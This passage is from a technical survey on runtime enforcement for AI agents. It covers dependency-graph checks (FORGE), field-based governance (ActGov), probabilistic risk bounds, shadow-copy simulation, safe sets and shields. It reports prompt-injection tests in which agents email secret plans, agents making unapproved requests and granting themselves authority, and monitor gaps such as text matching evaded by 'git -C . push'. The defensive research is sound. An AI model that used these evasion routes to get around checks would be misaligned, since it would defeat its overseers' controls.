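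Holding actions back also fails in practice when a later step depends on their effects. A mechanism cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, because nobody will reply to an email that was never sent. Similarly, a supplier won't issue a receipt for a payment it hasn't received, so the purchasing agent's payments must take effect before anyone can file their receipts. Insertion has limits too, since the mechanism may lack a secret key that an action requires.

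*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) accounts for these limits by classifying actions according to what the mechanism can do with them. The examples in the last column apply this scheme to the purchasing agent.

| The mechanism can | Example from Khoury and Hallé | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| prevent and perform the action | opening a file | filing a receipt |
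| only prevent it | sending an email | sending a message |
| only perform it | adding a delay | waiting |
| only observe it | – | a tick, a debit by another party |

Waiting is in the third row because an agent that is forbidden to wait still waits if it does nothing else. In Schneider's theory, every action belongs in the second row, and in the theory of edit automata, every action belongs in the first. Basin and colleagues use the second and fourth rows.

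### Filing the receipt before the deadline

Later enforcers don't need to hold back actions to meet a deadline. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, which can act without waiting for the system to act first. One of its policies comes from European data protection law and requires a company to delete a person's data within 30 days of a request. WhyEnf observes the request and orders the deletion just before the deadline passes if the company has not already deleted the data.

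Applied to rule C, this method would work as follows.

| Event | Age of the payment | Check that can only block | Enforcer that can also file |
|---|---:|---|---|
| pay 600 | 0 | allows the payment | allows it and records the deadline |
| tick | 1 | can do nothing useful | waits |
| tick | 2 | can do nothing useful | waits |
| tick | 3 | can do nothing useful | files the receipt just before the next tick |
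| tick | 4 | the rule is broken | the receipt is already on file |

The enforcer waits until the last moment to file the receipt, so the agent can still file it first. It intervenes only when the rule would otherwise be broken, so it can be transparent as well as sound. An enforcer that filed the receipt right after the payment would be sound, but it would interfere with agents that were going to comply.

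The method has to be fast enough. Hublet and colleagues require that

*t* > δ(system) + 2δ(communication) + δ(enforcer)

where *t* is the time between two ticks and each δ is a worst-case delay. The first covers the system's own processing, the second a message in one direction, and the third the enforcer's computation. The enforcer must also receive events in the order in which they happen. With a tick of one day, as in the deletion policy, the speed condition is easy to meet.

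A newer program by the same group, EnfGuard, keeps a queue of obligations and their deadlines. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), report that it handles 1,000 to 10,000 events per second, far more than one agent is likely to produce. They describe edit automata's ability to hold back actions as unrealistic, and EnfGuard doesn't use it. EnfGuard also derives its behaviour from a temporal formula, whereas, as Cassar points out, anyone who writes an edit automaton by hand must specify both the rule and when the automaton inserts or suppresses each action.

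Whether an enforcer can perform an action depends on the interface that the system provides. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) explains that an enforcer can typically cause data to be deleted if the system gives it a command for deleting specific items. An enforcer that files receipts would need write access to the company's records and a copy of each receipt. If the supplier never sent a receipt, the enforcer could file an empty form, which would satisfy the formula without giving the accountant the receipt.

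In some designs, the system or agent performs the missing action itself. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the enforcer determines that a task is due, and the autonomous system carries it out in place of its earlier plans once it reaches a stable state in which it can safely change its behaviour. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a check on a language-model agent that operates a car's functions. The check estimates the state that the agent's proposed actions would produce and works out which further actions the policy requires. It returns these to the agent, ready to execute, and approves the plan only once it includes every required action. In one example, the agent had to add two actions to close windows.

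For rule C, a check could likewise block the agent from ending its session until it has filed every receipt. This would remind the agent to file, but only an enforcer that can file receipts itself can guarantee filing by the deadline.

### Combining several checks

A company usually has many rules, and it is easier to write a separate check for each than one check for all of them. Separate checks combine easily in Schneider's setting. If several mechanisms run together and any of them can stop the program, they enforce the conjunction of their policies, so an execution goes through only if it complies with every one. For example, the bank can check rule A while a gateway checks rule B.

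The same holds for checks that only return verdicts on an agent's actions. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) combines three checks on an agent that orders stock: whether the agent has the authority to place the order, whether the budget covers it, and whether the data behind it is valid. When the checks leave the action unchanged and the strictest verdict is applied, the sequence of checks doesn't affect the result, and adding a check never lets more actions through. Besanson confirmed this by testing every combination of verdicts.

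Some systems add up scores from several checks, which can override a refusal by one of them. Suppose three checks each give an action 0 or 1 point and the system requires 2 points. An action passes if two checks approve it, even if the third refuses it. With a threshold of 2.5, one refusal would stop the action. In general, a weighted sum can override a refusal whenever the remaining checks can reach the threshold on their own.

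Requiring every check to pass is no longer enough when a check can change the action. In Besanson's system, the data check can replace a faulty unit cost with a trusted stored value, which changes the value of an order that the authority check has already approved. In one simulated case, the correction raised the order's value from 31.06 to 40.02, above the agent's limit of 35.54. If each check ran only once, on the original order, the system would place the corrected order despite the limit.

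The remedy is to run every check again on the corrected order. In a simulation of 10,164 decisions, checking only once let through 239 orders that broke a rule after the correction. With the second round of checks, no order broke a rule in any of 30 repetitions with different random seeds. Besanson deliberately set the limits between the original and corrected values, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it would. The simulation used retail data with artificial faults and no language model.

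If two checks can change the action, their order also matters. Suppose the budget is 100 and an agent tries to buy 20 units at a stated cost of 5 each, but the true cost is 10. A system that corrects the cost first calculates a total of 200 and cuts the purchase to 10 units. A system that applies the budget first calculates a total of 100 and leaves the quantity unchanged, so the total rises to 200 when it then corrects the cost. Besanson compared the two orders on 243 combinations of quantities, costs and budgets, and the results differed in 86. Besanson's system therefore always corrects the data first. With three or more such checks, one change may undo another, and the process is not guaranteed to end in general.

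Checks can also keep state, and errors can build up in it. The data check stores values it has accepted and later uses them as replacements. If it accepts a wrong but plausible value, it may later replace a good order with that value. In daily ordering, this happened 14.7 times per simulation on average. Requiring three consistent values in a row before trusting them reduced the average to 0.2, and using the median of the last three values reduced it to 1.83. In weekly ordering, the average fell from 1.83 to 0.07 with the first method and 0.13 with the second, although some simulations had no such errors before either change.

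Neither method detects the wrong value when it first arrives. More generally, a combination of checks finds only the errors that at least one of the checks can find. Besanson's guarantee also assumes that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action.

### Choosing rules for runtime enforcement

The theory applies to rules already stated precisely, but most organisations start with written norms such as "access must be authorised" or "decisions must be fair". *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for deciding which norms to enforce while an agent runs. The first step is to rewrite a norm as a concrete control that specifies who acts, the type of action, the resource affected, the precondition, the possible decisions, the evidence to keep and the person responsible. The next step is to score the control on six criteria.

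| Criterion | Suits runtime enforcement | Suits another method |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | prevention has to come before the action | people can assess the harm only afterwards |
| Observability | the system has the necessary facts in advance | key facts are missing or emerge later |
| Determinacy | the rule is crisp | the rule needs interpretation or balancing |
| Judgement | little social or ethical judgement | human judgement is central |
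| Reversibility | mistakes are hard to undo | someone can correct mistakes later |
| Evidence | logs show clearly what the control did | the evidence is ambiguous |

Koch applies the method to a purchasing agent that compares quotes and drafts orders for a company.

| Requirement | Suitability | Where to implement it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | high | a restricted vendor directory and a check before each order |
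| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | high | an approval step before the purchase |
| The agent uses only the systems it needs | high to medium | limited credentials and a check on specific tools |
| Supplier rankings are fair, explainable and open to challenge | low | the design of the ranking, audits and human review |
| Every change can be traced and replayed | medium to high | logging during the run, storage and review afterwards |

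The fairness requirement scores low because no precise test before an order could capture it. A check could enforce a substitute, such as a limit on the share of orders that go to one supplier, but the company might then mistake compliance with the limit for fairness. Good design can make a check much more effective. For the first requirement, giving the agent only purchasing tools and limited credentials leaves it far fewer ways around the list of approved vendors.

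Koch presents the criteria as rules of thumb, and they have not been tested beyond this example. They also don't cover whether the check can prevent the event that would break the rule, which is the most important distinction in the theory of Basin and colleagues. Rule C would meet several of the criteria because it is precise, needs no ethical judgement and depends only on facts that the system can record. But it is broken when the deadline passes, which a check cannot prevent, so the company would need an enforcer that can file receipts or a person to follow up on missing ones.

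## How does the check know the present state and the effect of the proposed action?

Blocking can enforce rule B, but the check must first determine whether the agent has read a confidential file since the last approval and whether the proposed call would send something outside. A log may not be enough to determine either, so the check needs a trustworthy account of the present state and a prediction of the state after the call.

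### Three sources of facts

| Source | Example for the purchasing agent | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tools' own records | the balance at the bank, the label on a file | nobody entered the label |
| The agent's history | whether a person has approved since the last confidential read | an event bypassed the recording |
| Text that a model interprets | whether an unlabelled contract is confidential | the model misreads it, or an attacker worded it to mislead |

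If another party has debited the account, the balance calculated from the agent's history will be too high. The check therefore needs the bank's record to apply Rule A, even though the balance may change again before the payment goes through. It needs the agent's history to apply Rule B.

### How FORGE tracks what a call depends on

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a check that stores the history as a graph instead of a list. Each node is an event (a message, a tool call or a tool result), and an arrow connects two events if the earlier one may have influenced the later one. A message from the language model depends on everything the model received, a tool call depends on the message that requested it, and a result depends on its call. Arrows also connect events across agents when one agent writes to another.

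When an agent proposes a call, FORGE waits until the graph is complete up to that point and then follows the arrows backwards. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, which can express dependence over any number of steps:

- Tainted(*e*) if *e* is untrusted input.
- Tainted(*e*) if *e* depends on some *e′* and Tainted(*e′*).

Two similar rules mark events that carry sensitive data, and a fifth blocks any external email with both marks. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, a document contained hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent emailed the plans in all five runs when only its prompt forbade it, and in none of the five runs with FORGE. It also completed a legitimate email task in every run.

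An ordinary log can show that an approval came before a call, but not that the two were related. This matters when several agents work at once. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. Their rule required the agent that queries the US drug-label database to obtain a new approval in each session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs. With it, no unapproved request went through, and the agents registered for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

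The graph errs on the side of too many arrows because a missing arrow can hide a violation, though an extra one can cause a false block. Once the model has read an untrusted email, the graph records everything the model writes afterwards as depending on that email, even if the email had no influence. To measure the effect of the extra arrows, the researchers compared two policies on the attack benchmark AgentDojo. The first, from an earlier system called FIDES, refuses any consequential call once untrusted content has entered the context. The second examines where each argument came from, so the agent can still pay an account that the user named. In all three rows below, the agent (GPT-4o) also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

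| Check | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Origin of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The finer facts nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with little loss of security. The benchmark counted some of the remaining attacks as successful even though FORGE had blocked them. Excluding those, the attack success rates are 0.3% and 0.2%, and all the successful attacks worked through the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE doesn't check.

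Some arguments have no clear origin to trace. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name appears only in a directory listing, alongside every other name. FORGE therefore works out which file is the largest and requires the agent's choice to match. This check can fail if the agent reads the listing again after the deletion, because the next-largest file would then qualify. It can also fail if a search result contains only the attacker's chosen file, which would then count as the largest. So FORGE also refuses the deletion if any listing in the history has a different largest file.

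### Letting a model fill in the fields

Some facts are available only in ordinary language. In one of FORGE's applications, an assistant tells a manager when someone is free, and a language model checks whether the reply reveals why the person is busy at other times. The model rejected a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments, and the next version gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues point out that each time the model fails to recognise such a reason, privacy is breached, and that its error rate under attack is unknown.

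*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits what a language model contributes to the check. It describes each proposed call with a set of fields, each with a fixed list of possible values. Ordinary code fills in the fields it can compute from the tool's specification, the task's permissions and the history. The model fills in only the fields that require interpreting text, and logical formulas combine the results into further fields. Fixed rules then determine whether the call goes ahead.

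Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the agent proposes to send the money to an account number it found in a suspicious email.

| Field | Filled in by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Does the call send money or data out? | code | yes |
| Does the task permit payments? | code | yes |
| What is the account number for? | language model | payee |
| Where did the account number come from? | language model | untrusted injected content |

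A rule forbids payees that come from untrusted content, so the system refuses the payment. The model doesn't have to judge whether the payment is safe, and it can't create a new kind of permission. But it can still output the wrong value. If the email caused it to output "explicit user target", the rules would treat the attacker's account as one the user chose.

In tests with four models on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with ActGov, while 3.1% to 6.9% succeeded without a defence. When there was no attack, ActGov lowered the share of tasks completed by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers developed the rules on half of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack and tested them on the other half, so the test cases were similar to those used to develop the rules.

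The system blocked far too much in unfamiliar settings. With rules developed on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the model DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks. It completed 60.0% with rules developed on AgentDyn itself and 76.7% with no defence.

### When a file has no label

A missing fact can cause either kind of error. Suppose the purchasing agent reads `terms.pdf`, which nobody has labelled, and then tries to email a supplier. One version of rule B blocks a send if the agent has read a file marked confidential and nobody has approved since. In Datalog, any fact the check cannot derive counts as false, so the file counts as not confidential and the email goes out.

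The alternative is to allow an email only if every file the agent has read is marked public or a person has approved the email. A missing label then blocks the email, even if the file is a price list from the supplier's own website.

| If the label is missing, the check assumes the file is | The file is in fact confidential | The file is in fact public |
|---|---|---|
| not confidential | missed violation | correct |
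| confidential | correct | false block |
| unknown, and escalates | a person decides | a person decides |

The same convention has the opposite effect on approvals. If a person approved the email by telephone and nobody recorded the approval, the check treats the email as unapproved and blocks it, even though it was permitted. The monitor similarly flagged legitimate actions in the replayed benchmark logs.

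A rule's author therefore has to decide how the rule should treat each missing fact. FORGE's AgentDojo policy, for example, tests every destination of an outgoing message. A message with an empty destination field would pass because there would be nothing to test, so the researchers added a rule that blocks such a call when untrusted content may have influenced it. ActGov includes "unknown" among the possible origins of an argument, so its rules can treat an unclear origin differently from a trusted or an untrusted one.

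### Four ways to predict the effect

| Method | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read the call's arguments | arguments that state the effect | effects that the arguments don't mention |
| Apply a hand-written transition function | a correct rule for every tool | tools without a rule, or with a wrong one |
| Run the action on a shadow copy | a copy that behaves like the original | outside services that nobody can copy |
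| Ask a learned model | training data that cover similar actions | unfamiliar or deceptive actions |

The check can judge many calls from their arguments alone, such as a payment of a stated amount. But a tool's name can be misleading. Fetching a web page sounds like it only reads data, but it also sends the page's address to an outside server, and an agent can put text from a contract in that address. FORGE's policy therefore checks both whether the address contains data and where the address came from.

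### Projecting the next state

A transition function can track consequences that no single call reveals. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) write the predicted state as *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where *s* is the present state and *t* is the proposed tool call. Their monitor holds the call, computes *s′* and tests it against the policy. If *s′* breaks the policy, the monitor discards the prediction and refuses the call. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the monitor's present state, so an error in Δ can also distort later checks.

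Their main application is tracking which files contain sensitive data. Each shell command gets one of five hand-written rules. A copy is sensitive if the original is, and a file that combines two others is sensitive if either is. The other three rules cover redaction, new files that are clean, and new files that are sensitive.

The initial facts may be uncertain. In the researchers' example, a classifier gives `a.txt` a 90% chance of being sensitive and `b.txt` a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The agent redacts `a.txt`, combines the result with `b.txt` and sends a copy to an outside company.

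| Step | The result is sensitive if | Probability if the facts are independent | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| redact `a.txt` | `a.txt` is sensitive and redaction fails | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| combine with `b.txt` | either part is sensitive | 27.2% | 30.0% |
| copy the result | the combined file is sensitive | 27.2% | 30.0% |

The middle column multiplies 0.9 by 0.1 to get 0.09, then 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. The last column makes no assumption about how the facts are related. Redaction might fail only on sensitive files, which gives 10%, and the two parts of the combined file might never be sensitive at the same time, so their probabilities add up to 30%. A policy that blocks sends with a leak probability of 30% or more would block this one only under the second calculation.

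The independence assumption can be badly wrong for tools. If a redaction tool misses a name once, it will probably miss it again on a second pass. If two passes each fail 10% of the time and always miss the same names, they fail together 10% of the time, not the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

Rounding each probability to "yes" or "no" is also risky. Suppose two messages have a 45% and a 25% chance of containing secrets, and the cut-off is 50%. Both round to "no", so a call that uses both is allowed. But the chance that at least one contains secrets is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

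To find the highest possible risk in general, Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider every probability distribution μ over the true-or-false combinations of the facts. They keep only distributions that match the known probabilities and obey the transition rules, and compute

R\* = max over μ of the total probability of the combinations in which the policy is broken.

The example's six facts have 64 possible combinations, but *n* facts have 2ⁿ, which soon becomes too many for a check that has to answer quickly. The researchers therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Pairs are enough to express the rules because any rule can be split into steps with at most two inputs. This simplification, a semidefinite program, allows every valid distribution and also some sets of numbers that no distribution could produce, so its maximum can be higher than R\* but never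 lower. It may cause extra false blocks, but it never underestimates the risk that follows from the stated probabilities and rules.

They tested the method on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, 197 from Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 from ATBench, leaving out those too large for an exact calculation. At risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98.3% of the actions it blocked did exceed it. Sampling under the independence assumption caught only 60% to 70% of the risky actions on Intercode. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

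These results show that the approximation is close to the exact answer, but they don't measure how many real leaks the check would prevent, because the researchers generated the classifier's probabilities at random and added the final send to the Intercode runs themselves. In practice, the probabilities would have to come from testing. If a redaction tool made no mistakes in 100 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 3%. The researchers also assume that attackers can't affect these failure rates, which is a strong assumption for a classifier that reads text an attacker may have written. Over long runs that merge many files, the worst-case bound can approach 100% even when each file is probably harmless, and the check would then block almost everything.

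### Trying the action on a shadow copy

A check can also carry out the action on a copy of the system and inspect the result. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, built for simulated agents in military medical evacuation, military supply and civilian data protection. The check applies each call to a copy of the simulated world, tests the resulting state and rolls the copy back. The call takes effect in the simulation only if that state passes the test.

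In one evacuation task, the agent asks to open a data channel between two networks. The request doesn't mention any patient, so reading its arguments wouldn't reveal a problem. On the shadow copy, the check can follow the open channels from each medical record. It finds that with the new channel open, a record could reach a partner who isn't allowed to have it, so it blocks the request before any record has moved.

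The researchers wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs for each military domain, and five of each for the civilian one. In the military domains, every attack succeeded without the check, but at its strictest setting the check blocked them all and allowed every harmless run. The researchers then generated 400 variations per military domain, and the check again made no errors. With samples this size, the true rates could still be as high as 1.8% for missed attacks and 2.0% for false blocks. The variations also came from seven scenario types that the researchers designed themselves.

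The effect on an agent's work was measured with a scripted planner that had no information about the rules and tried to deliver a patient's record as fast as possible.

| 400 simulated missions | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reached a forbidden state | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |

The check refused at least one call in 308 missions. The planner found a permitted alternative in 248 of them and gave up in the other 60, where no permitted destination was reachable. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, also took part in 12 missions under each condition. When an attacker had planted instructions, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 missions without the check and in none with it. Twelve missions are too few for a precise estimate. When there was no attack, the check refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission.

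Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that they could apply an action and undo it because their world was simulated. The copy was as accurate as the original because both ran the same code. A real check could copy a directory or a test database, but not the bank or the supplier who receives an email. To predict effects on them, it would need a simulation, which is a hand-written transition function and can be wrong in the same ways.

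The study also found that a check can fail despite a good prediction if it doesn't apply the prediction everywhere or starts from false facts. Three tools could place a medical record without triggering the location test, so an agent could open a forbidden channel while no record existed, which broke no rule, and then create the record. The agent could also grant itself the authority to release a record. The researchers extended the location test to every tool that places records and added the issuer of each authority to the history, so the agent's own grants no longer count.

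### Learned predictions

A learned model could cover actions for which nobody has written a rule or built a copy. Markov models learned from an agent's traces are weakest on rare events, which include the destructive actions that are most important to predict. A language model could read an unfamiliar command and describe its likely effect, but if it confidently described a harmful command as safe, the check would let the command through.

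Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work. A program would generate a transition rule for each new command or script as the agent writes it, and the risk calculation would account for the possibility that the rule might be wrong. This would require a realistic estimate of how often such rules are wrong, including for scripts that an attacker influenced.

### Shell commands and generated programs

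A shell command's text often doesn't contain enough information to predict its effect. The command `find . -name '*.log' | xargs rm` finds log files and deletes them, so its effect depends on which files are in the directory when it runs. The command `python cleanup.py` contains even less information, because the instructions are in another file, which the agent may have written a moment earlier. A check could read that file, but the script might download more code or act differently depending on the data it finds.

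Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to model commands such as `xargs` by hand, even though the Intercode tasks are among the simplest in this area. They consider it impossible to write rules in advance for the scripts real agents produce, and warn that an attacker could disguise a harmful command as one the rules treat as safe. Simple text matching has the same weakness. In another application, FORGE recognises an attempt to publish code by looking for `git push` in the command. A test for that text alone would miss `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

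A sandbox reduces the need for prediction by limiting what a program can do. If a script runs without network access, it can't email the contract, whatever its code contains. The system can also give the script a copy of the files, compare the copy with the original when the script finishes, and apply the rules to the actual changes. This shadow copy covers only effects inside the sandbox. Palumbo and colleagues object that sandboxes are usually too coarse, since one that blocks all external email also blocks legitimate messages. If a script must call an outside service, the sandbox needs an opening, and the check must judge each request that passes through it.

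Narrower tools make the effect easier to determine from the call. If the PocketOS agent could have reached its cloud provider only through a tool called `delete_volume`, whose only argument was the volume's identifier, the check would not have had to recognise a deletion inside a `curl` command. It would still have had to look up in the provider's records whether the volume held production data, which the agent had guessed.

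## How many steps ahead must the check look?

Accurately predicting an action's effect may not be enough, because an action can be harmless in itself and still leave no safe way to continue. Suppose the purchasing agent's account holds 1,000, and the company's payroll system will soon make a debit of 600 that the agent cannot stop. The agent proposes to pay a supplier 500. A check that predicts only the next state calculates a balance of 500, finds that rule A (the balance never falls below zero) holds, and allows the payment, after which the payroll debit takes the balance to −100.

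The last chance to prevent the overdraft is to refuse the payment of 500. Once that payment has gone out, the payroll debit will overdraw the account even if the check refuses every later payment. The state with 500 in the account and payroll still due is a dead end, meaning a state that breaks no rule itself but leaves the agent unable to prevent a violation.

### Computing the safe set

A check can avoid dead ends by testing whether an action's next state belongs to the *safe set*. This is the largest set of states that meets three conditions:

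- Every state in the set obeys the rules.
- No action of the environment leads out of the set.
- In every state, the agent has at least one action that stays inside the set.

A program can compute the set by starting with all the states that obey the rules and removing any that fail the second or third condition. Shrinking the set may cause other states to fail, so the program checks the remaining states again until a pass removes nothing. This must eventually happen if the model has finitely many states.

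In the payroll example, a state consists of the balance and whether payroll has gone out. The first pass removes every state in which payroll is still due and the balance is below 600. The second pass removes nothing, because the balance in every remaining state covers any payroll still due, and the agent can always wait. The agent must therefore keep at least 600 in the account until payroll, so its payments before then can total at most 400.

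A second debit shows why one pass may not be enough. Suppose the tax office collects 200 after payroll.

| Pass | States removed | Balance needed before payroll |
|---|---|---:|
| start | any balance below 0 | 0 |
| 1 | below 600 before payroll; below 200 between payroll and tax | 600 |
| 2 | below 800 before payroll | 800 |
| 3 | none | 800 |

Each pass checks one environment step further ahead. For example, the second pass removes a balance of 700 before payroll, because payroll would reduce it to 100, which is too little for the tax. If the program stopped after the first pass, the agent could pay 400, and the two debits would then bring the account to −200.

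The program does all this before the agent starts work. During the run, the check still predicts only one step and looks up whether the resulting state is in the safe set.

The purchasing agent's rules need very different amounts of look-ahead.

| Rule | What the program removes | Environment steps it must look ahead |
|---|---|---:|
| A, with payroll due | balances below 600 | 1 |
| B: no unapproved send after a confidential read | nothing | 0 |
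| C: a receipt within 3 ticks of each payment | every state with a missing receipt | 4 |

Only a send can break rule B, and the check can refuse it, so a one-step check is enough. A tick can break rule C. For this rule, the first pass of the removal procedure removes states with a payment of age 3, and later passes remove those with a payment of age 2, 1 or 0. No state with an outstanding receipt remains, so the check has to refuse every payment. This result matches the theory of Basin and colleagues.

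### Supervisors for tool-using agents

In the 1980s, Ramadge and Wonham developed supervisory control, the theory behind this computation, which engineers apply to systems such as production lines. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) defines a supervisor as a function that maps the actions so far to the set of actions permitted next. That set always includes every uncontrollable action. The theory produces the *maximally permissive* supervisor, which blocks an action only if every acceptable supervisor would have to block it.

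*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to the tool calls of language-model agents. Its main example is an agent that plans a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and starts the rollout. An incident can freeze releases at any moment, and no release may go live during a freeze.

Gu and Zhu also require that every run can still finish, either with a live release or by giving up, so a supervisor can't refuse everything. Their program therefore also removes a state if no path inside the set leads from it to a finished run. Removing states under one rule can expose new cases under the other, so the program alternates between the two rules until neither removes anything.

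They tried five models of the release process.

| Model | States | States left | Can the agent release? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The supervisor can prevent a started rollout from completing, and freezes never end | 27 | 22 | no |
| As above, and it can also abort a rollout | 28 | 25 | no |
| As above, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | yes |
| As above, but a started rollout completes by itself | 30 | 24 | no |
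| As above, but publishing is a separate step | 32 | 30 | yes |

In the first model, an approval followed by a freeze leaves the agent stuck. It has broken no rule, but it can never use the approval or finish the run. The fourth model is more realistic, since deployment systems usually complete a rollout without further calls from the agent. If an incident caused a freeze during the rollout, the release would still go live, and the supervisor could not stop it by refusing a call. Every state with a rollout under way is therefore a dead end, so the supervisor can never let a rollout start.

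Every safe supervisor has to refuse the rollout, so a better check would not solve this problem. Gu and Zhu instead change the deployment system. In the fifth model, the rollout only stages the release, and the agent publishes it with a separate call. The supervisor can refuse that call during a freeze and allow it afterwards.

The numbers in the table are for a supervisor that can also prevent a person from approving a patch. When Gu and Zhu made human approvals and test verdicts uncontrollable in the fourth model, the only states left were the 6 in which the run had already finished. No supervisor could then be safe and guarantee that runs could finish. The fifth model worked whether or not these events were controllable.

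These proofs are about a model, and they hold in the running system only if the model starts in the right state, each real step matches the model's step, every unsafe situation counts as forbidden in the model, and no action or outside event bypasses the supervisor. Gu and Zhu expect most errors in the interface that matches each tool call to an action in the model. For example, if the interface matched the deletion of a production database to the action for deleting a staging one, the supervisor could allow the deletion even though it applied its rules correctly.

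### Blocking an action or replacing it

Blocking works for the purchasing agent because the agent can always wait. A car keeps moving if a check refuses its next action, so the check may have to brake or steer instead. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem et al., 2015) proposes a mechanism that can make such corrections, called a *shield*. It corrects the outputs of a hardware design when they would violate a safety property. After the design violates the property, the shield may depart from the design's outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps.

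A program builds the shield by solving a *safety game*, which the environment wins if it can force a violation and the shield wins otherwise. The safe set consists of the states from which the shield can always win.

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A learning agent improves by trial and error, so without protection it may have to cause accidents to learn how to avoid them. The shield can be a *pre-shield*, which gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or a *post-shield*, which replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) points out that a post-shield is easy to derive from a pre-shield, since it only has to pick one action from the safe list. The post-shield should keep the agent's choice whenever it is on that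 list.

In simulated control problems, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents with pre-shields outperformed those with post-shields. Replacing an action is also awkward when the agent acts for a user. If the purchasing agent proposes to pay 500 before payroll, a post-shield could reduce the payment to 400, which would keep the account safe but give the supplier a partial payment that nobody chose. Refusing the payment instead would let the agent ask the supplier to wait until payday.

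The safe set depends on what the mechanism can do as well as on the rules. If the mechanism can file a missing receipt before the next tick, a payment of age 3 is no longer a dead end, and the check can allow payments under rule C.

All these methods need a model of everything in the environment that affects safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates this model automatically for small grid-based games, such as one where the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and computes the shield once before training. It can do this because the game's code determines what can happen after each move. A bank or cloud provider offers no such code, so developers have to write the model themselves or learn it from observations.

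When the model includes chance, there may be no state from which the agent is completely safe. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes *probabilistic shields* for such cases. These compute the probability that the system will stay safe after each action and block the action if that probability is below a threshold. The threshold can be fixed or depend on the best action available.

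### Estimating risk from past runs

*ProbGuard*, published in 2025 as Pro2Guard, applies a similar threshold to a model learned from the agent's traces. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than 10 minutes. Turning on the stove and going to fetch a parcel are each harmless alone, but together they can lead to a fire.

*ProbGuard* describes each situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It learns a Markov chain over combinations of these facts, adding one to the count of every transition that the domain's rules allow. It then computes the probability that the agent will stay safe starting from each combination. If this is 86% for the current situation and the user's threshold is 90%, *ProbGuard* intervenes. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt, but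 the agent may ignore the warning.

The researchers tested household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Intervention | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

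Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented almost all unsafe runs, but it also blocked more than four-fifths of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Warning the agent instead preserved far more useful work and still prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs, so the agent often changed its plan when told about the danger.

The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. *ProbGuard* gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. At 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 70%, the earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before the violation, but it also raised an alarm on every safe run.

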